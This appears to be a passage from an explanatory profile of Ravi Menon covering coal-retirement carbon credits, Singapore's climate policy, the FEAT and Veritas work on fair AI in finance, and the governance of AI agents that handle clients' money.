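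The credits still lacked buyers in May 2026. Singapore lets companies use approved foreign credits to offset up to 5% of the emissions on which they pay carbon tax, which creates a little demand. S&P Global assessed credits eligible in Singapore at S$31 a tonne, or less than US$25, well below the price range that Francia said suited that market. His case relies on the carbon tax, which rose to S$45 in 2026 and is due to reach S$50–80 by 2030. ACEN planned to start building the solar farm in 2027 or 2028. By late 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had issued credits for the plant.

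The second pilot, a coal plant in Mindanao, looks less certain. The Asian Development Bank had hoped to help close it as early as 2026, five years before its private operators' contract ends. The Philippine energy department still presented it as a pilot in October 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *DOE backs private sector's carbon credit plan for coal plant retirement* (2025). But the department was reportedly reconsidering an early closure because it may need the plant's power while it repairs a large hydroelectric complex.

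The war between the United States and Iran has made it harder to pay for closing coal plants early, because owners who earn more from coal will want more compensation to give it up. The war made existing plants more valuable in the short term, and governments in the region increased coal generation to protect supplies, according to Argus Media's *Transition credits can shift SE Asia from coal* (2026).

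### Objections and design rules

Critics often complain that transition finance keeps polluting businesses alive by rewarding small improvements. Menon acknowledged that "greening the brown" could be greenwashing in disguise. His answer was to define transition activities by scientific thresholds consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Such thresholds make vague claims harder, but a borrower can still meet the criteria when it takes the money and miss its targets years later.

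Paying coal owners to close could also encourage people to build coal plants in the hope of a payment. To guard against this, Verra's rules require that construction began before 31 December 2021 and that the plant had a power contract of at least 20 years in place before 31 December 2023. The owner cannot convert the plant to another fossil fuel and, if it is a private producer, must promise not to build more coal capacity.

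That promise does not bind anyone else. Fallasch, Schneider and Hermann (2025), in *Assessment of VCS methodology VM0052 on Accelerated Retirement of Coal-Fired Power Plants*, point out that another company wants to revive plans for a 700-megawatt coal plant in the same city as the South Luzon pilot. The Philippine moratorium on new coal plants, in place since 2020, exempts projects that were already planned. If built, the new plant could cancel much of the benefit of closing the old one.

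An expert group convened by the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality standards for credits, considered it essential for a country to pledge not to build new plants using the same fossil fuel, according to ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026). In April 2026, the council was still assessing a transition credit method. The group's advice will not affect that decision, because the council judges each method by the rules in force when the developer submitted it.

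The hardest objection to answer is that a plant might have closed anyway. Verra's method compares the cost of running the plant with the cost of closing it and buying other power. It finds the first year in which closing would cost no more than running, subtracts a year for uncertainty, and treats the result as the latest the plant would have closed without credits. If the plant is legally required to close earlier, that date is used instead.

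Fallasch and colleagues think this approach is generally appropriate, but they find the one-year margin too crude because the calculation depends on forecasts of electricity costs many years ahead. They want developers to test a range of assumptions. They also describe a country that moves its coal exit from 2040 to 2037 after a project has locked in ten years of credits. Under the rules they examined, the project would keep earning credits for the last three years, even though the law would have closed the plant by then. A draft revision of Verra's standard would largely fix this by limiting each crediting period to five years.

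The other weakness is leakage. New renewable plants need to cover only 10% of the coal plant's capacity at the start and 40% by the end of the first crediting period. Because solar panels produce nothing at night, that 40% can replace as little as 9% of the coal plant's electricity. The method deducts emissions from the power sources that supply the rest, but the larger their share, the more the number of credits depends on an estimate.

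The South Luzon project should do much better than this minimum. At the average running hours for Luzon's power plants in 2024, the planned solar farm would generate about 1.9 million megawatt-hours a year, compared with about 1.6 million from the coal plant. The project is therefore a good test of whether full replacement is affordable, though it gives little indication of what a less ambitious developer might do under the same rules.

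Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group critical of weak offsets, paid for the study by Fallasch and colleagues. But the International Energy Agency, which is more supportive of the idea, also wants credits issued only where the revenue demonstrably brings a closure forward.

Menon has conceded that carbon markets work badly. In his 2024 speech he said some forest projects had reduced deforestation by less than claimed. He pointed to Singapore's research programme on measuring such projects and to CAD Trust, a shared database that links carbon registries. The database can help stop two buyers from claiming the same credit, but not show what would have happened without the project.

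### Ambassador for Climate Action

Menon became Singapore's climate ambassador on 1 April 2024, three months after he left MAS. He represents Singapore at international climate forums and works with local businesses on opportunities in a low-carbon economy. As Senior Adviser to the National Climate Change Secretariat (NCCS), the unit in the Prime Minister's Office that coordinates climate policy, he also advises on policy across the government.

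The post gives him influence but no power to decide policy. Ministers set the carbon tax and answer for it in Parliament, and a chief negotiator handles the UN climate talks. Grace Fu, the minister for sustainability and the environment, delivered Singapore's national statement at COP31 in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *'Climate action demands international cooperation'* (2026).

Menon's 2024 speech summarises well what he has argued for as climate ambassador. He said that Asia would decide whether the world controlled climate change, because it produces more than half of global emissions and will account for 90% of future growth in energy demand. His first priority was to phase out coal. Asia's coal plants emit about a seventh of the world's greenhouse gases, but they supply a region where 150 million people still have no electricity. He estimated that retiring a plant five years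 early would cost US$70 million per gigawatt, apparently excluding the cost of replacement power.

His second priority was electricity grids, since the best places for solar, wind and hydropower are often far from the cities that need the power. He put the cost of transmission lines and storage across Asia at almost US$2.4 trillion over ten years. The third was to protect forests, peatlands and mangroves, which absorb carbon. This was relatively cheap. At US$20 per tonne of carbon dioxide, he said, South-east Asia could halve its rate of deforestation. To pay for all this, he proposed three "enablers": blended finance, carbon credits and clear standards for each industry, the same tools he had developed at MAS.

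Blended finance and carbon credits are partly substitutes for a high carbon price, which Menon would have preferred. At COP28 he said his "top wish" was for governments to price carbon properly, at around US$100 a tonne, which would make both unnecessary. He also said Singapore's planned carbon tax increases did not go far enough. Few governments in the region are likely to accept a price that high soon, so the substitutes may be needed for a long time.

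Menon returned to the subject of power grids in July 2026, after a lecture at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, where he is a distinguished fellow. He called energy "the new water" and urged South-east Asian countries to trade it as they trade goods (Lim, 2026, *Energy is the new water, says climate ambassador Ravi Menon*). Countries with spare renewable power could sell it to those without enough. Singapore, which has little land for solar or wind farms, would be one of the main buyers. The region has discussed a shared grid for two decades, and the obstacles include cost, differing technical standards and governments' reluctance to depend on their neighbours for electricity.

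Menon was still ambassador in July 2026, and the National University of Singapore lists him as ambassador and NCCS adviser. According to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, he also chairs the advisory boards of FAST-P and of the Asia-Pacific network of the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero, a group of financial institutions with climate commitments. He co-chairs the Coalition to Grow Carbon Markets, an international group that promotes demand for carbon credits.

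His charitable work centres on ImpactSG, which encourages philanthropy in Singapore and Asia. He serves on the boards of The Majurity Trust, which funds social causes, and the Singapore Indian Development Association, a community self-help group. He is also a trustee of the National University of Singapore and chairs its Innovation and Enterprise Committee.

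## Artificial intelligence in his public agenda, 2018–2026

At the Singapore FinTech Festival on 12 November 2018, Menon released principles for the use of AI in finance. Banks had long used statistical models to score borrowers and detect fraud. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past data instead of following rules that people write, could improve predictions but made the results harder to explain.

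In his speech that day, Menon set three conditions for the responsible use of data. Banks had to be able to explain what their algorithms produced and could not "hide behind the black box", meaning a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. Humans had to remain accountable for decisions driven by AI. The outcomes had to be ethical, unbiased and socially acceptable. He believed the principles were the first in the world that a regulator and its industry had written together, and he expected to update them. MAS was also funding research on AI and data analytics through a S$27 million grant scheme, which included a call for proposals on explainable AI.

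### The FEAT principles

FEAT stands for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. A bank's loan-scoring model shows what each principle means in practice.

Fairness means the model should not systematically disadvantage a group unless the bank can justify it. If applicants from one district get lower scores, the bank should check whether address helps predict repayment once income and existing debts are known, and stop using it if it does not. Ethics means holding the model to at least the standards that apply to staff. If loan officers may not lend to people who clearly cannot repay, the model may not approve such loans either, however profitable the interest.

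Accountability means that someone with enough authority has to approve the model and that the bank answers for it, even if a supplier built it. A rejected applicant should also be able to appeal and correct wrong data. Transparency means telling applicants that the bank uses such a model and, if they ask, explaining which data affected the decision and how.

These aims can conflict. A simple model is easier to explain but may misjudge more borrowers. A bank testing for bias against an ethnic group needs to know its customers' ethnicity, which some would prefer to keep private.

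### Public trust and the "social license"

Six months later, Menon (2019) argued in *Can the three musketeers click?*, a lecture at the Bank of France in Paris on 14 May, that finance needed technology to win back customers and cut costs, and that neither finance nor technology would get far without trust. He named three threats to that trust: cyber-attacks, leaks of customer data, and the misuse of data analytics and AI.

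Menon said financial institutions would not get the "social license" to use AI widely unless the public trusted them to use it responsibly. A social licence is public acceptance, which a firm can lack even when its actions are legal. He listed four issues to address: the privacy of personal data, the explainability of results, human accountability for decisions made by self-learning systems, and the acceptability of the outcomes. The last three closely follow FEAT. In 2018 he had treated data protection as a separate duty.

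The argument gives banks a commercial reason to behave well, but trust is an imperfect test of whether they do. Customers may trust a bank because they don't know it uses a scoring model.

One of Menon's own examples in Paris shows how hard his four tests are to pass. He described a system at the Chinese insurer Ping An that judges from small changes in facial expression whether borrowers are lying about why they want the money. The company had built it from 30,000 videos of real lending cases and said it had helped reduce credit losses by 60%. Menon presented it as an example of better risk management and raised no objection. But the 60% is Ping An's own figure, and it does not measure how many honest people the system turned away. It is also hard to imagine how the company could satisfactorily explain to a customer that it refused a loan because of a small change in facial expression.

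### The objection that FEAT was voluntary

FEAT had no legal force and set no minimum standard. It did not specify how large a gap between groups was acceptable or how detailed an explanation had to be, so a bank could endorse all four principles without changing any of its models.

MAS set hard limits in other areas. In the same Paris lecture, Menon said it expected banks to keep unscheduled downtime of critical systems within four hours a year and to report significant cyber incidents within one hour. He also announced mandatory cyber-hygiene rules for every financial institution in Singapore, including prompt security patches and multi-factor authentication.

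The difference is defensible. Regulators can count hours of downtime, but in 2018 they had no agreed way to measure a model's fairness, and a rule written for that year's models might soon have been out of date. The approach also fitted Menon's view that MAS should not write rules for a technology before its risks became material. Banks still had to follow data protection law and MAS's ordinary risk management rules, but FEAT gave no new right to a customer refused a loan in 2019.

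### Veritas

MAS started Veritas in November 2019 to make the principles measurable, working with banks, insurers and technology firms. In early 2022 the consortium, which by then had 27 members, published five white papers and an open-source software toolkit.

According to MAS, the papers included a checklist for each stage of building a model and separate methods for assessing fairness, ethics and accountability, and transparency. Among the member firms, Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software firm Truera applied the transparency method to credit scoring and marketing, and Swiss Re and Accenture tested the fairness method on insurance underwriting. UOB, AXA and Accenture worked on ethics and accountability in marketing and fraud detection. The first version of the toolkit automated only the fairness calculations. A second version, released in June 2023, also covered the other principles.

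Under the fairness method, a bank first decides what a fair result would be. It then identifies the personal attributes that could lead to unfair treatment, such as age or sex, and checks whether the model produces unintended bias. The first step is the hardest, because reasonable definitions of fairness can contradict each other.

A hypothetical bank has 1,000 loan applicants in each of two groups. In group A, 800 would repay, and in group B, 600 would. The bank's model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whichever group they belong to. It approves 760 people in group A (720 good borrowers and 40 bad ones) and 620 in group B (540 and 80). The model is fair in that good borrowers have the same chance of approval in either group, but unfair in that it approves 76% of group A and only 62% of group B. To close the gap, the bank would have to refuse more good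 borrowers in group A or lend to more people in group B who will default. Better prediction would not help, because a perfect model would widen the gap by approving 80% of group A and 60% of group B.

Software can calculate both gaps in seconds, but someone has to decide which one matters and how much of it to tolerate, and Veritas left that choice to each firm. The data are also incomplete. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it rejected would have, so it has to estimate part of the calculation.

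Veritas was a real advance on the earlier principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency because it gave banks that wanted to comply a procedure to follow. It did little about banks that did not want to comply, since using the toolkit was voluntary. The firms that designed the methods were also among those the methods would be used to assess.

### GFTN and the 2024 keynote

Menon returned to financial technology in October 2024, when MAS announced GFTN with him as chairman. GFTN then had about 40 staff, according to Kok's *Singapore ex-central banker aims to spearhead global fintech growth with new non-profit*. Menon wanted it to help governments adapt fintech to local conditions and to connect them with bodies such as the World Bank and the IMF. He was particularly interested in Africa and Latin America, where he saw room for better payment, invoicing and online commerce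 systems.

GFTN has four lines of business: conferences, advisory and research services, digital platforms for firms, and an investment fund for technology start-ups. Menon can no longer turn an opinion about AI into a rule, as he could at MAS. He can only persuade, and he speaks as the head of an organisation whose purpose is to help fintech grow.

He gave a keynote at the FinTech Festival on 6 November 2024, a week after the launch. Ang (2024), in *AI risks in fintech need to be managed*, reported that he saw huge benefits for finance if the industry managed the risks. He listed mostly the same risks as in his Paris lecture: privacy, black-box systems, accountability and unacceptable outcomes. He attributed the black-box problem to the amount of data, the complexity of the algorithms and the way AI systems change over time. He also warned that models trained on incomplete or biased data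 could make plausible but unsound predictions, leading to bad credit or investment decisions. He thought that, further ahead, combining AI with quantum computing could bring large opportunities and unprecedented security problems.

He was blunter about accountability than before. "You cannot charge a machine for negligence in a court of law," he said. "You need to charge a person." A regulator can also fine the bank, as MAS did repeatedly in the 1MDB case, but finding an individual at fault is harder. If a data team built the model, a committee approved it after it passed its tests, and it later changed as it learned from new data, both the team and the committee may have acted with reasonable care. A bank can reduce the problem by naming in advance one executive who is accountable for the model.

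### Limits on AI agents

By 2026 Menon's concern had moved from AI models that advise banks, for example by scoring loans, to AI agents that can make payments or place trades themselves. Meta's agent Muse, which can make bookings and purchases for its user, had more than 10 million downloads within about two months of its September launch.

On 17 November 2026, Menon told HSBC's Singapore Wealth Investment Summit that banks and wealth managers must set strict limits on the autonomy of AI agents that handle clients' money, Tan (2026) reported in *Banks, wealth managers must curb AI agents' autonomy over clients' money*. He expected agents to bring investors significant gains, but he thought existing safeguards might not contain the risks because agents decide and trade quickly and on their own. He set out five pillars for governing them, whose initials spell "ALPHA", the investment industry's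 word for returns above the market's.

His main comparison was between an AI agent and a human portfolio manager. A family office, which manages one wealthy family's money, often hires an outside manager and lets that person decide on individual trades. He asked, "Why would we grant an AI agent looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager?"

Such a manager works under a mandate, a written agreement on what to invest in and how much risk to take. It might allow only listed shares and government bonds, cap any one company at 5% of the portfolio and forbid borrowing. The comparison is useful because wealth managers already know how to write mandates, and a mandate offers an option between letting an agent act without limits and approving each of its actions, which would remove most of the benefit.

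The first problem with the comparison is speed. A mandate might cap each trade at S$10,000 and require a review of the account every morning. A human who makes five trades a day could trade S$50,000 between reviews. An agent that makes 2,000 trades overnight could trade S$20 million. If each trade costs 0.1%, the client would lose S$20,000 before the morning review, even if prices had not moved and every trade was within the cap. A limit on total trading would prevent this, but a mandate written for a human may not contain one.

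An agent's independence also differs from a manager's. An experienced manager who gets an odd instruction will probably phone the client, and has a licence and a reputation to lose. An agent that misreads an instruction may act on it at once, and punishment can deter only the people and firms behind it. Shiao (2026), in *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?*, adds that agents can be hacked and that nobody has settled who is to blame when they go wrong. Some American banks are changing their user agreements to make customers responsible for what their agents do.

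In one respect an agent is easier to control than a human trader, because a bank can route the agent's orders through a separate program that blocks those outside the mandate and records the rest. Such a system would make it much harder to hide losses for years, as rogue traders have done.

But no individual mandate covers what happens when many agents do the same thing. Shiao points out that agents could quickly move customers' deposits out of low-interest savings accounts, depriving banks of cheap funding and, in a crisis, making a bank run worse. Each transfer might be sensible and fully authorised. Human managers can panic together too, but they act more slowly and differ more from one another than thousands of copies of the same software. The Financial Stability Board, where Menon once chaired a committee, warned in June 2026 that autonomous AI brings risks that can "materialise at great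 speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

Menon's question is therefore best read as setting a minimum level of restriction. An agent should have no more freedom than a good human manager, and its speed is a reason to give it less. His remark about existing safeguards supports this reading.

Alvin Tan, a minister of state, said the same day that Singapore wanted guardrails for AI in finance but that they must be proportionate to the risk. He had an economic reason to be careful about strict rules. In CNA's *Trust, innovation key to Singapore's efforts to grow and generate wealth* (2026), he named AI research and its use in finance among the ways the country could generate wealth. The two positions are compatible if the limits depend on what an agent can do, so that one that can empty an account has many more limits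 than one that summarises market news. They would conflict over cases in between, such as an agent that rebalances a small retirement portfolio once a month.

Menon also joined the economist Michael Spence on a panel about AI and jobs at that week's FinTech Festival. Speakers there said that AI could "lift or remove the junior worker" and that the result was a choice (Low, 2026, *AI can 'lift or remove the junior worker'*).

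### MAS's work on AI since he left

MAS has moved closer to formal supervision of AI under Menon's successor, Chia Der Jiun. Under guidelines it proposed in November 2025, MAS would expect financial institutions to identify the risks of their AI systems and control those risks from design to retirement, with more controls where the AI could do more harm. In *Creating the future of finance*, Chia (2025) said that firms had asked for more regulatory clarity. Such guidelines are not law, but MAS considers them when judging how well a firm manages its risks. They would so answer part of the old objection to FEAT, though they too state principles and leave the detail to firms.

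The detail is to come from Project MindForge, an industry consortium that began while Menon still led MAS. It published a framework of AI risks in early 2024 and a handbook for executives alongside the draft guidelines. MAS also runs PathFin.ai, where firms share AI tools that have worked for them. It grew from 20 participating institutions to more than 100 in four months. Another programme, BuildFin.ai, brings firms and researchers together to work on common problems, starting with software that transcribes Singlish, the local form of English.

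In July 2026 MAS and a group of firms published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, a white paper on AI agents. It proposes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's intended actions before they happen, to prevent any outside its mandate or risk limits. Agents act so quickly that a review the next morning would come too late. Firms have tried the idea in payments, wealth management and compliance, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026).

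A bank can build such checkpoints around its own agents, but it has much less control over an outside agent that a customer uses. If the customer has given the agent a password, the agent looks like the customer to the bank and can do whatever the customer can. JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted outside agents partly for this reason. On 19 November, two days after Menon's speech, Chia told the public not to give agents their login details, as Goh (2026) reported in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*.

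MAS plans to replace passwords with a common "Know Your Agent" protocol, which would let a bank establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate (Benicia Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). For instance, a customer might authorise an agent to pay household bills of up to S$500 a month, and the bank would refuse any other request. The protocol would not stop an agent from making poor decisions within its mandate, and it leaves open who pays for them. The day before, Gan Kim Yong, deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, had made safe transactions by agents one of three national AI "missions" for finance, along with preventing financial crime and financing small businesses (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote*).

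The banks expect to let outside agents in eventually. Leong Yung Chee, the chief financial officer of UOB, called it "inevitable in due course, but within bounds". UOB already has 30 internal bots that work as agents, and he said the rules for customers' agents lagged behind those for a bank's own. Benicia Tan (2026), in *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings*, reports that he also complained that something new now arrives before the bank has had time to test the last thing in a sandbox. That is a problem for the sandbox approach MAS adopted under Menon in 2016, which needs time for trials.
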